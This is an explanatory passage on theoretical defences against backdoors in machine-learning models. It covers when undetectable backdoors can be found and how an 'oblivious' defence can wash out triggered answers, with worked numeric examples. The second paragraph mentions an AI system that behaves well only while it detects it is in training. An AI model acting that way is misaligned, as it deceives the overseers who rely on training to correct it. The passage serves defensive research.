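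If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for circuits of logic gates whose size is polynomial in the number of inputs, because such circuits can obfuscate the changed answer. Kaneko's attacker can't use this obfuscation, because poisoning doesn't let an attacker choose $f^*$ directly. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with only a few layers of gates.

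Defence is possible only because the trigger $x^*$ is chosen at random. If the attacker could pick it, the original and backdoored functions could be symmetric, and a defender would have no way to tell which one had been altered. Khaddaj and colleagues met a similar problem with training data. Real attackers, however, do pick their triggers. Christiano and colleagues discuss the same weakness in the application that interests them most, an AI system that behaves well only while it detects signs of being in training, since that system's trigger would not be random either. They think defences that examine how a function reaches its answer, like the check on leaf depth, are more promising there than defences that rely on learning.

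### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove a backdoor that no one can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs. It builds on a 1980s method for correcting a faulty program without finding out which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 45, the user picks a random number, such as 80. The program computes 27 + 80, which gives 07, then 45 − 80, which wraps around to 65, and finally 07 + 65, which gives 72. The chance that at least one of the three steps goes wrong is at most 45%, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

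The same idea works for a backdoored model if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. To estimate the answer for an input $x^*$ that may be triggered, the defender runs the model on two random points on a line through $x^*$. If the points lie 4 and 6 units from $x^*$ in the same direction and the answers are 11 and 15, the answer rises by 2 per unit, so the value at $x^*$ should be 3. The model's output on $x^*$ itself doesn't matter. The method chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like a typical input. The attacker can't have corrupted the answers to many typical inputs without reducing the model's accuracy, which the defender can check. The defender repeats the process and takes the median of the estimates, so that the few corrupted answers don't determine the result.

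Small errors in the answers become larger errors in the estimate. If the two answers were 11.1 and 14.9, the estimate would be 3.5 instead of 3. In the basic theorem, errors can grow by a factor of about 20 times the number of inputs, or over 60,000 for an image with 3,072 numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three classes of correct answers:

| The correct answers are close to | What the defender gets | Main cost |
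|---|---|---|
| A linear function | A safe answer for one input at a time | Errors grow in proportion to the number of inputs $n$ |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | A safe answer for one input at a time | Errors grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$ |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | A whole clean model | The defender needs some correctly labelled examples |

A Fourier-heavy function is a weighted sum of parities in which no nonzero weight is tiny. Each parity depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". Shallow decision trees are an example of Fourier-heavy functions. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from trusted examples. For trees whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, this is faster than the best known way of learning a new model.

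All these methods need only the model's answers, so it makes no difference how well the attacker has hidden the backdoor in the weights. They also avoid a weakness of randomised smoothing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proposed this method, which averages a model's answers over inputs close to $x^*$, as a defence against triggers that make small changes. But an attacker who knows how far the smoothing reaches can use a larger trigger or corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input.

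The guarantee limits the attacker's influence on the final answer to a stated amount, but it doesn't ensure that each answer is correct. It also requires that the inputs be spread evenly over a convex region or over all strings of yes-or-no values, and that the correct answers be close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial of the inputs. Photographs of streets aren't distributed this way, and there is no evidence that the name of a sign is close to such a function of the pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their theorems as preliminary evidence that this approach could one day work for real models.
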